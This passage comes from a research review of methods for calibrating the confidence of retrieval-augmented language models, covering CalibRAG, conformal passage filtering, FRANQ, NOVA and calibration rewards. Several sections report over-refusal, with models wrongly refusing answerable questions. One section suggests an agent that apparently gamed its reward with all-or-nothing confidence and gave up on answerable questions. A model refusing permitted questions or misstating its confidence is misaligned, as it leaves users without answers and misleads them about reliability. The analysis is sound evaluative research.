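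Their main test gave Qwen-2.5-7B ten passages, none of which supported the correct answer. The table compares the rule with no intervention and with a single uncertainty threshold. Overall accuracy counts both correct answers and proper refusals. The last two columns cover only the questions the model should have been able to answer. "Refusal-trained" refers to a version of Qwen trained on examples with unhelpful passages to answer what it knew and refuse the rest.

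| Model | Method | Overall accuracy | Wrongly refused | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 29.0% | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary | Single threshold | 43.7% | 77.0% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | Two-stage rule | 52.3% | 28.2% | 10.4% |
| Refusal-trained | None | 62.0% | 27.0% | 15.8% |
| Refusal-trained | Single threshold | 67.3% | 46.2% | 9.8% |
| Refusal-trained | Two-stage rule | 72.9% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

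A single threshold prevented wrong answers but caused many more refusals. The two-stage rule reduced both, apparently because it could return to the closed-book answer when the passages were useless. The figures for the ordinary model may be unreliable, however. If it refused 28.2% of the questions it should have answered and got 10.4% wrong, it answered 61.4% correctly. But the paper reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.240 for correct answers. Because the questions were split almost evenly between those Qwen should answer and those it should refuse, that score should have been at least about 0.45. The results for the refusal-trained model do not have this inconsistency.

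The test also favours any rule that ignores passages, because the ordinary model, with no added rule, was more accurate without passages (42.7% overall) than with ten useless ones (29.0%). A mixture of gold, false and irrelevant passages would show whether the rule also uses passages when it should. False passages are likely to mislead it. If one changes a hesitant answer of 1932 into a consistent answer of 1936, uncertainty falls just as it would after a gold passage, and the rule may count that fall as a gain in knowledge.

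### Predicting which document will help

*Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents CalibRAG, a method that estimates confidence earlier, before the model has written anything. It trains a separate function to predict whether a document will lead a user to a correct decision. In this setting, the user asks the system for a paragraph of guidance on a topic and then uses it to answer a question.

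The training labels come from simulated users. For questions from three existing datasets, the researchers retrieved 20 documents per query and had Llama-3.1-8B write guidance from each one. A second copy of the model acted as the user, answering the question ten times using that guidance, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. Each document's label was the fraction of correct answers, so seven out of ten gave 0.7. The training set contained 20,870 examples, which implies more than 200,000 simulated answers, though the researchers had to collect them only once.

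The forecasting function reuses Llama's internal representation of the query and document. It adds a small set of trainable weights and a final layer that outputs a probability, but leaves the original model unchanged. It also takes the simulated user's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Training rewards the function for predicting the share of correct answers as closely as possible. A system then uses it in four steps:

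1. Retrieve 20 documents for the query.
2. Predict the chance of a correct decision from each document, and put the document with the highest prediction first.
3. If that prediction is below 0.5, rewrite the query and repeat the search and the scoring once.
4. Write the guidance from the best document and give the user its predicted probability as the confidence.

One example shows how CalibRAG differs from ranking by relevance. The question was which president was the first to be impeached, and the original retriever's top document described the 1974 proceedings against Richard Nixon. The simulated user answered "Richard Nixon", and a model trained to state its confidence rated it 9 out of 10. CalibRAG chose a document about Bill Clinton that mentioned Andrew Johnson as the first president to be impeached. It predicted a 92% chance of a correct decision, and the user answered correctly.

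The table compares CalibRAG with a version of Llama that the researchers trained to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They used the Contriever retriever for the general question sets, Natural Questions and WebQA. The other three sets are medical, and for these they used a medical retriever that CalibRAG had not been trained with. Accuracy is the share of the simulated user's answers that were correct.

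| Questions | Accuracy, stated confidence | Accuracy, CalibRAG | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, CalibRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 36.0% | 46.6% | 0.183 | 0.031 |
| WebQA | 35.6% | 44.2% | 0.175 | 0.097 |
| BioASQ-Y/N | 53.7% | 70.8% | 0.466 | 0.241 |
| MMLU-Med | 41.4% | 57.2% | 0.339 | 0.063 |
| PubMedQA | 43.6% | 62.2% | 0.387 | 0.225 |

CalibRAG improved accuracy and ECE on all five sets, but its calibration was much less reliable on the medical questions. Its ECE was above 0.2 on two of the medical sets, so its percentages would need checking before anyone used them in a new field. Its ECE on MMLU-Med was 0.063 but varied greatly between the three training runs (standard deviation 0.065).

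A further experiment on WebQA, this time with the BM25 retriever, measured the effects of better documents and better confidence separately. CalibRAG still reduced ECE from 0.193 to 0.078 when the system kept the retriever's original top document. Reranking documents by the model's stated confidence instead raised accuracy to 42.4%, close to CalibRAG's 43.8%, but ECE was 0.208. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the trained forecast. Reranking by stated confidence is also slower, because the model must write guidance from every document before stating its confidence.

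CalibRAG had an ECE of 0.106 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.477 for a standard reranker whose relevance scores were used as confidence. This comparison makes CalibRAG look better than it should, because relevance scores are designed to rank documents, and a score of 0.8 isn't meant to imply that 80% of answers will be right.

Searching again helped less. On medical questions from BioASQ, running a second search when the predicted probability was below 0.6 raised accuracy from 35.0% to 36.5%, but it also raised ECE from 0.250 to 0.271. The researchers attribute the higher ECE to underconfidence, because the new documents improved the answers more than they raised the predicted probabilities.

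The largest uncertainty is about the users, because no people took part in the tests. CalibRAG still did better than the alternatives when the researchers repeated the tests with two other language models as users. The researchers interpret temperature as a sign of a person's tolerance for risk, but a higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, which may have little to do with how a cautious or hurried person uses advice.

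CalibRAG's training labels are based on known correct answers, so it learns to predict whether an answer is correct rather than whether a document supports it. But it can only learn signs of correctness that appear in the query, the document and the model's own knowledge. If most of its training documents are accurate, a clear but false statement that the bridge opened in 1936 will look much like the documents that led users to correct answers. The published tests did not include planted false documents, so they do not show whether CalibRAG would recognise one.

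### Filtering passages with a guarantee

The methods above don't guarantee a particular error rate. Geissler and colleagues tried to get such a guarantee with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past examples to set a threshold. They applied it to the retriever's scores and discarded passages that scored below the threshold before the model read them.

Calibration uses questions whose correct source documents are known. The retriever returns ten passages for each question, and the researchers mark the correct ones. On RAGBench, a collection of 12 question sets, a passage counts as correct if it comes from the right document. On Natural Questions, where documents are longer, it must also share enough wording with the reference answer. The researchers then choose an error rate *α*, such as 10%, and set the threshold so that about 90% of the correct passages score above it.

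For example, take 99 correct calibration passages and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A new correct passage is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among those scores, including the bottom and the top. It falls below the threshold in ten of these positions, so it passes with a probability of 90%. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{kept} \mid \text{correct}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The argument requires no assumption about how the retriever works or how its scores are distributed. It does require exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new passage with any calibration passage would not change the probabilities. Moving from encyclopedia questions to financial ones, or changing the retriever, could break this assumption. The guarantee holds on average over many passages, not necessarily for each question or topic.

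Geissler and colleagues state the guarantee as the probability that a kept passage is correct, but their calibration procedure only establishes the probability that a correct passage is kept. Suppose a retriever returns 1,000 passages, of which 200 are correct. With a 90% guarantee, the filter should keep about 180 of those, but it might also keep 500 of the 800 wrong ones if they have high scores. Then only 180 of the 680 kept passages, or 26%, would be correct, far below the 90% an operator would expect from the guarantee as stated.

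Even the valid guarantee applies only to correct passages that reach the retriever's top ten. Geissler and colleagues found that leaving out the passages the retriever misses weakened exchangeability, and they propose checking how often the filter keeps at least one passage. With an error rate of 10%, they expect it to keep at least one for about 90% of questions. The table compares this rate with the effect of filtering on Llama-3-8B's answers, which GPT-3.5 scored for what the researchers call answer consistency.

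| Questions | At least one passage kept | Answer score, unfiltered | Answer score, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| CUAD | 94.8% | 51.6% | 57.1% |
| HotpotQA | 97.9% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| eManual | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| FinQA | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| TAT-QA | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

Filtering raised scores on some question sets but lowered them severely on others, especially the two financial sets, FinQA and TAT-QA. On TAT-QA the filter discarded every passage for 38.6% of questions, so the model had to rely on its memory, which is unlikely to include the figures in a particular company's accounts. The diagnostic rate was useful as a warning, since filtering reduced the score substantially in all three cases where the rate was well below 90%. On Natural Questions the rate was almost exactly as expected,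 but filtering made no difference to the answers, perhaps because the filter kept about 75% of all passages.

After the model has answered, a classifier estimates whether the answer is consistent with the remaining passages. For each passage, it calculates the model's average attention per token, relative to attention on the whole context and on the answer so far. A logistic regression then combines these ratios from every part of the attention mechanism into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier adds little computation, but it needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

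Geissler and colleagues report that the classifier detects inconsistent answers "with a chance of up to 77%". This figure is an AUROC of 0.77, which measures how well the classifier ranks answers, not the share of inconsistent answers it catches. The AUROC was around 0.87 on the training data, and scores fell by up to 16 percentage points when the researchers tested the classifiers on other groups of datasets.

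A version that also used attention to the question and the system's instructions did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.82. The researchers still prefer the weaker version because they suspect the stronger one partly learned which subjects tend to produce errors, such as finance, instead of whether the passages support the answer. Their concern is reasonable if the score is meant to measure that support, but knowing that finance is difficult could still help an operator who only wants to find wrong answers in a familiar field.

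The false bridge passage can pass both stages. It has nearly the same words as the gold passage, so BM25 would give it a similar score. If the model then answers 1936, that answer is also consistent with the passage. The calibration labels record where a passage comes from. This is useful when an organisation has a trusted set of documents, but it gives little protection if one of those documents is wrong or out of date.

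### Estimating support and truth separately

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) addresses this weakness by treating support and truth as separate quantities. It calls an answer faithful if the retrieved text supports it. Its method, FRANQ, estimates how likely the answer is to be faithful, and then uses different estimates of truth for faithful and unfaithful answers. The combined estimate is

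$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \phi\,t_F + (1 - \phi)\,t_U,$$

where *φ* is the probability that the answer is faithful, *t<sub>F</sub>* the probability that it is true if faithful, and *t<sub>U</sub>* the probability that it is true if unfaithful. An unfaithful answer can still be true, because the model may have learned the fact in training.

Suppose the model answers 1936 after reading the false passage, and *φ* is 0.95. If *t<sub>F</sub>* is 0.90 and *t<sub>U</sub>* is 0.30, the result is 0.87, which is far too high. If the method has evidence that the passage is unreliable and sets *t<sub>F</sub>* at 0.40, the result drops to about 0.40. The faithfulness check gives the same value in both cases, so the correction depends on how well the method estimates *t<sub>F</sub>*.

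FRANQ takes *φ* from AlignScore, a model that rates how well one text supports another. Rounding that rating to yes or no consistently made the results worse. Calibrating the estimates of truth against labelled answers helped considerably, raising one of the reported scores from 0.586 to 0.692. Calibrating faithful and unfaithful answers separately added at most 0.006 to any of the four scores. XGBoost, a more flexible method that learns from the same measurements, matched separate calibration on one score and did worse on the other three. Without calibration, FRANQ added an average of 1.7 seconds per question to the time Llama 3B, a small open model, took to generate its answer.

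The study also deliberately corrupts the retrieved text so that the model tends to give answers that are faithful to it but false. This is a good test because a method that assumes supported answers are true should fail it. It also shows that *t<sub>F</sub>* has to measure whether the retrieved text is trustworthy. If FRANQ were calibrated on mostly accurate passages, its estimates for faithful answers would be too high in a collection with more errors. An operator who moves FRANQ to a new collection would therefore need some answers checked against an independent source, even if the answering model and the retriever stay the same.

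## Training models to discount poor passages

An organisation that can change a model's weights can also train the model to judge its passages before it states its confidence. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on example responses that follow written rules. Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on both the answer and the confidence. Researchers had earlier trained models to refuse when they lacked an answer, with less success. All of these experiments used small models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters.

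### NOVA's rules

Liu and colleagues found that models stayed confident when false passages contradicted the gold passage, and became more confident when unhelpful passages accompanied the gold passage. They designed NOVA to correct both faults. Each of its three rules specifies how the answer and the stated confidence should depend on the passages.

| Rule | Condition | What the model should do | Bridge example |
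|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict independence | A counterfactual passage is present | Answer and state confidence as if closed-book | Given one passage for 1932 and one for 1936, rely on neither |
| Noise invariance | An irrelevant passage is present | Answer as if that passage were absent | Given the 1932 passage and the octopus passage, use only the 1932 passage |
| Parametric fallback | No gold passage is present | Answer and state confidence as if closed-book | Given only the octopus passage, rely on memory |

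Noise invariance, which means that irrelevant passages leave the model's confidence unchanged, follows from Bayes' rule because such passages are not evidence for or against an answer. Parametric fallback, in which the model ignores a poor passage and relies on its own knowledge, is riskier. Joren and colleagues found that models can answer correctly by combining an insufficient passage with what they already know, and fallback would lose those correct answers.

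The conflict rule is hard to apply because a model can't tell a counterfactual passage from a gold one. Liu and colleagues' prompt therefore has the model label a passage "highly relevant" if it states an answer, whether or not the answer is true. If highly relevant passages contradict one another, the model answers from its own knowledge. If they agree, or if only one passage states an answer, the model answers from the passages.

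This version does not protect against a false passage that nothing contradicts. If the 1936 passage is retrieved with the octopus passage, the model should answer 1936 under the prompt's rules, although the formal rules require a closed-book answer. The training examples have the same gap because they include false passages only alongside a gold one. Whenever only one passage states an answer in training, that answer is correct.

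### When a reliable source and an unreliable one disagree

The conflict rule treats all sources alike, which is hard to defend when they differ in reliability. Suppose a model's closed-book confidence in 1932 is 0.40, or odds of about 0.67. A page from a state archive gives 1932 and is nine times as likely to turn up if that year is right as if it is wrong. An anonymous post gives 1936 and is half as likely to turn up if 1932 is right as if it is wrong. If the two sources are independent, together they multiply the odds by 4.5, to 3, so the confidence should be 0.75. The conflict rule leaves it at 0.40, which would be correct only if the two sources cancelled out.

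The rule also applies regardless of the number of sources. One false page makes the model disregard five accurate ones, so anyone who can add a page to the collection can stop the model from using retrieval for a particular question.

Liu and colleagues defend the rule as a way to improve calibration, and accept that it will not always produce the right answer. They argue that a model often can't determine which source is correct, and that low confidence is then better than high confidence in an arbitrary choice. The argument is reasonable for passages without a publisher or date, like those in their example, but much weaker when a system has information about where its documents come from.

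Even without information about the sources, falling back on memory may not be the best policy. In the example, the question is about the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*. A gold passage gives Rigel VII, and two false ones give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the contradiction, disregarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which appears in none of them, with 10% confidence. Liu and colleagues present this as a success, and the confidence is much better. But a model that picked one of the three planets at random would be right a third of the time, so 33% would be an accurate confidence. Telling the user that the sources disagree would be more useful still.

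The rule also requires the model to return to its closed-book confidence, which was even less reliable in the same study. Llama's average ECE was 0.538 closed-book and 0.455 with passages from BM25. A model that followed the rule literally would therefore replace one source of overconfidence with another. In practice, the training also selects responses whose confidence matches the outcome, which probably explains the low figure for "Xenon Prime".

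### From the rules to training examples

Liu and colleagues built the training set from HotpotQA questions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the counterfactual, relevant but insufficient, and irrelevant passages. They put the passages into groups of three. Some groups had a gold passage and at least one counterfactual passage, some had a gold passage and unhelpful ones, and the rest had only unhelpful ones.

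Each model then wrote 16 responses per question. In every response, the model judged each passage and the group as a whole, applied the rules, and gave an answer and its confidence in that answer. A series of filters removed most of the responses. The table shows how many remained for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Stage | Responses left |
|---|---|
| All responses | 96,000 |
| Answer, confidence and judgments in a readable format | 78,200 |
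| Passages and group judged correctly | 35,255 |
| Reasoning refers to the rules | 28,790 |
| Best response for each question | 4,895 |
| Question also survived the filters for three other models | 2,801 |
| Equal numbers of each kind of passage group | 1,945 |

The models then trained on their own surviving responses for two passes through the data. The reasoning did not have to come from a stronger model, although Gemini had written the passages.

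The filters are approximate. More than half of Llama's readable responses misjudged a passage or the group, so the judgment filter probably matters a lot. The rule filter only looks for words such as "rules" and "Step 4", the step in which the prompt tells the model to apply the rules, so it can't detect reasoning that mentions a rule and then misapplies it.

Keeping only the best response to each question could even encourage overconfidence. The researchers kept the response with the lowest Brier score, which is lowest for 100% confidence in a right answer or 0% in a wrong one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly only a quarter of the time. If its responses are independent, at least one of 16 will be correct about 99% of the time. A correct response with 100% confidence gets a perfect score, so the filter may keep it, and training on it may teach the model to state 100% where 25%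 would be accurate. The results suggest that other parts of the training outweighed this effect, but the researchers did not measure it separately.

### NOVA's results

Liu and colleagues tested four models, giving them three passages with each question. Gemini generated most of the passages. The questions came from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and two smaller sets of reasoning questions. Two of the models were versions of Llama and Qwen that the AI company DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its larger R1 model. The table gives average ECE, with AUROC in brackets.

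| Model | No change | Rules in the prompt | Training on answers and confidence only | NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 (0.605) | 0.314 (0.667) | 0.353 (0.686) | 0.266 (0.751) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 (0.730) | 0.323 (0.697) | 0.315 (0.722) | 0.264 (0.768) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.407 (0.657) | 0.373 (0.615) | 0.440 (0.603) | 0.311 (0.679) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 0.437 (0.654) | 0.388 (0.571) | 0.517 (0.573) | 0.344 (0.723) |

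NOVA had the lowest average ECE and the highest AUROC for every model, but all four ECE scores were still above the 0.25 rule of thumb.

For Llama, putting the rules in the prompt achieved about two thirds of the reduction without training. NOVA uses the same kind of prompt, so fine-tuning accounts for the further fall from 0.314 to 0.266. With the other three models, the prompt lowered both ECE and AUROC, which means their confidence moved closer to their accuracy overall but became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning improved both ECE and AUROC.

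Training on the answers and confidence labels without the reasoning helped Llama and Qwen less and raised the ECE of both DeepSeek models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning about passages matters more than the labels. However, the DeepSeek models had learned to reason at length before answering, and training on answers without reasoning may have made them do this less. Training a third version on step-by-step reasoning without the rules would show whether the rules help.

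The researchers tried to separate the effects of the rules. They divided the questions by whether several passages, only one or none stated an answer, and replaced the untrained model's responses with NOVA's in one group at a time. For Llama, the overall ECE fell from 0.411 to 0.336 when they replaced responses in the several-passage group, 0.377 in the one-passage group and 0.347 in the no-passage group. Training helped in all three groups, but least when only one passage stated an answer. The test does not show that each rule caused the gain in its own group, because every replacement response came from a model trained on all three rules.

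Accuracy rose by 1.15 to 1.67 percentage points for three of the models but fell by about 5% for Llama. Liu and colleagues nevertheless defend the conflict rule by writing that falling back does not hurt accuracy. Llama's lower ECE must have come from lower confidence, since a drop in accuracy alone would have raised an overconfident model's ECE. If Llama's confidence exceeded its accuracy throughout and its accuracy fell by five percentage points, its mean confidence fell by almost 20 points.

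Gemini wrote both the training passages and most of the earlier test passages, so the tests with real retrievers are more informative. The next table shows average ECE on the same four question sets, using passages from Wikipedia.

| Model | BM25, no change | BM25, NOVA | Contriever, no change | Contriever, NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.455 | 0.249 | 0.472 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 0.345 | 0.517 | 0.306 |
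| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.418 | 0.297 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 0.520 | 0.380 | 0.548 | 0.415 |

The improvements were larger than on the synthetic passages, averaging 0.146 with BM25 and 0.191 with Contriever. With Contriever, Llama's AUROC also rose from 0.616 to 0.812. NOVA therefore does more than recognise Gemini's writing style. But DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B was still badly calibrated after training. Its calibration error of 0.415 was barely better than the 0.422 it got with P(True), which needs no training.

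Sampling was another strong alternative for the DeepSeek models. On the synthetic passages, using agreement between samples as confidence produced an average ECE of 0.190 for the untrained DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B and 0.170 for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, both much lower than the scores for NOVA's stated confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, sampling worked poorly before training (0.342) and much better afterwards (0.177). An organisation that can generate several answers per question should therefore compare sampling with NOVA on its own model before paying for training.

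### A reward for honest confidence

NOVA's training data contains only responses that the filters selected. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its failed attempts. Xuan and colleagues' method compares several attempts at each question and makes those with higher rewards more likely. They trained search agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Because rewarding correctness alone had left agents very confident in their mistakes, the researchers made the reward also depend on the agent's stated confidence.

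One version subtracts a Brier penalty. With *y* and *ĉ* as in the Brier score, and *λ* as the weight of the penalty, the reward is

$$R = y - \lambda(\hat c - y)^2.$$

At full weight, *λ* = 1, a correct answer with zero confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong answer with zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues were concerned that an agent could settle for failing safely. Their alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward, is

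$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left[1 - (1-\hat c)^2\right] & \text{if correct,} \\ -\beta_2\,\hat c^2 & \text{if wrong,} \end{cases}$$

where *β*<sub>1</sub> and *β*<sub>2</sub> are positive weights. A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. The table compares the two rewards, with both weights set to 1 for illustration.

| Stated confidence | Full Brier penalty: correct / wrong | Margin-separated: correct / wrong |
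|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 / −0.25 | 1.75 / −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 / −0.81 | 1.99 / −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 / −1 | 2 / −1 |

To find which confidence earns the most, let *p* be the true probability that the answer is correct. The expected margin-separated reward is

$$E(\hat c) = p\left(1 + \beta_1\left[1-(1-\hat c)^2\right]\right) - (1-p)\,\beta_2\,\hat c^2.$$

Its derivative with respect to *ĉ* is

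$$E'(\hat c) = 2\beta_1 p(1-\hat c) - 2\beta_2(1-p)\hat c,$$

which equals zero when

$$\hat c = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}.$$

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. If the two weights are equal, they cancel and the best confidence is *p*. But if *β*<sub>1</sub> is twice *β*<sub>2</sub>, an agent with a 40% chance of being right earns the most by stating 57%. Xuan and colleagues require only that the weights be positive, which allows unequal weights that would train the agent to misstate its confidence.

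The full Brier penalty also favours honesty, but it adds little reward for improving on hard questions. An honest agent's expected reward is *p*² under the full penalty and *p* + *p*² under the margin-separated reward with weights of 1. Raising its chance of success from 10% to 20% therefore adds 0.03 under the full penalty and 0.13 under the margin-separated reward.

Xuan and colleagues also tried a Brier penalty with *λ* = 1/3. They attribute the better results of their own margin-separated reward to its strict separation between right and wrong answers, but the one-third Brier reward also separates them, giving at least 0.67 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. If both *β* weights are 0.5, the margin-separated reward is exactly 1.5 times the one-third Brier reward. Any real difference between them must come from the choice of weights or from the separate penalty for badly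 formatted responses.

### What the reward changed

The next table compares agents trained for correctness alone with agents trained on the new rewards. The training data included Natural Questions but not SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Each cell gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| Model | Reward | Natural Questions | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 43.1% / 0.528 / 0.600 | 34.8% / 0.610 / 0.702 |
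| Qwen2.5-3B | Full Brier | 22.3% / 0.091 / 0.941 | 21.2% / 0.027 / 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Margin-separated | 45.5% / 0.303 / 0.699 | 36.6% / 0.192 / 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 61.1% / 0.363 / 0.563 | 40.7% / 0.441 / 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full Brier | 65.2% / 0.221 / 0.693 | 24.4% / 0.050 / 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Margin-separated | 69.3% / 0.238 / 0.637 | 40.9% / 0.150 / 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 45.7% / 0.452 / 0.634 | 42.2% / 0.287 / 0.874 |
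| Qwen3-4B | Full Brier | 28.5% / 0.115 / 0.918 | 33.1% / 0.036 / 0.973 |
| Qwen3-4B | Margin-separated | 45.5% / 0.272 / 0.724 | 41.8% / 0.106 / 0.929 |

The margin-separated reward improved calibration on both sets and kept accuracy close to or above its previous level. The full Brier penalty produced the lowest ECE but usually reduced accuracy severely. For Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, the one-third penalty gave results close to those of the margin-separated reward, with 44.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.307, as expected from their similar formulas.

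Judging by the published scores, the smallest agent may have achieved its low ECE by stating only 0% or 100% confidence. Under the full Brier penalty, its ECE and Brier score were identical to three decimal places on all three question sets in the study, as they would be if it used only those two values. Its accuracy and AUROC fit that pattern too. If so, on Natural Questions it gave zero confidence to about 69% of its answers, nearly all of them wrong, and full confidence to the rest, about 71% of which were right. Since its accuracy had roughly halved, it had apparently given up on many questions it could have answered.

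The same pattern may have persisted under the margin-separated reward, where the smallest agent's ECE and Brier score on Natural Questions were both 0.303. If so, the agent still gave full confidence to about a third of its wrong answers and zero confidence to more than a quarter of its right ones. In theory the reward favours graded probabilities, but the agent seems to have learned to report mostly full or zero confidence.

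The trained model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.600 to 0.699. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence by a formula after training, can't change how answers rank by confidence. It lowered ECE only from 0.528 to 0.500, but Xuan and colleagues fixed its one setting in advance, and fitting that setting to data would have made it a stronger baseline.

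Xuan and colleagues tested whether the training transfers to the live web by connecting the agents to a commercial search service and repeating SimpleQA Verified. They report better calibration than with correctness-only training and nearly the same accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 76.18% for Qwen2.5-3B, rose from 70.28% to 71.01% for Qwen2.5-7B, and fell from 85.27% to 84.97% for Qwen3-4B.

Xuan and colleagues describe the web as the noisier setting, but their agents found answers there much more often. Qwen2.5-3B had scored only 36.6% with the copy of Wikipedia. The test is therefore good evidence that the gains persist when the search engine changes, but it reveals little about what happens when the search results get worse. They also applied the reward to agents with a code interpreter. Calibration improved on mathematics problems but remained poorer than in the search agents, especially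 on the hardest problems.

### Training models to refuse

Training a model to say "I don't know" has worked less reliably than training it to give accurate percentages, though it seems simpler. Zhou and colleagues compared two approaches on Qwen-2.5-7B. In refusal tuning, the researchers find questions the model can't answer and train it to refuse them, without any passages in the prompt. In-context fine-tuning puts passages into the training prompts. One version, the refusal-trained Qwen discussed earlier, used only unhelpful passages. Other versions used gold passages, or both kinds, and always trained the model to answer.

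The table shows results with ten unhelpful passages and with one gold passage among nine unhelpful ones. Accuracy again counts proper refusals as correct. The Brier scores here include refusals, unlike those discussed earlier from the same study.

| Training | Wrongly refused, no gold | Accuracy, no gold | Brier, no gold | Accuracy, one gold | Brier, one gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.325 | 86.3% | 0.079 |
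| Refusal tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 0.408 | 83.0% | 0.127 |
| In-context, unhelpful passages | 27.0% | 62.0% | 0.216 | 78.7% | 0.164 |
| In-context, gold passages | 0% | 40.0% | 0.204 | 82.7% | 0.068 |
| In-context, both kinds | 0% | 43.0% | 0.189 | 82.0% | 0.085 |

Refusal tuning nearly doubled the rate of wrongful refusals when no passage helped. The model learned to refuse more readily but not to disregard bad passages. Its score on Zhou and colleagues' measure of resistance to unhelpful passages fell from 0.191 to 0.138.

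In-context fine-tuning with unhelpful passages raised that measure to 0.632 and reduced wrongful refusals, but it made the model neglect good passages. When one passage contained the answer, the model refused 17.1% of the questions it should have answered, and its Brier score was twice as high as before training. The versions with gold passages made no wrongful refusals because they answered every question. They had the best Brier scores when no passage helped, so a model can become better calibrated while losing the ability to refuse.

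Joren and colleagues had also fine-tuned Mistral on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the correct answers. In their introduction, they report that this can make the model refuse more often but answer fewer questions correctly. Later in the paper, they report more correct answers in many cases, though the fine-tuned models still answered wrongly more often than they refused. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the training, since the researchers tried several. In one version, they replaced the answer only when the context was insufficient, which could reduce correct answers by teaching the model to refuse questions it could have answered from memory.
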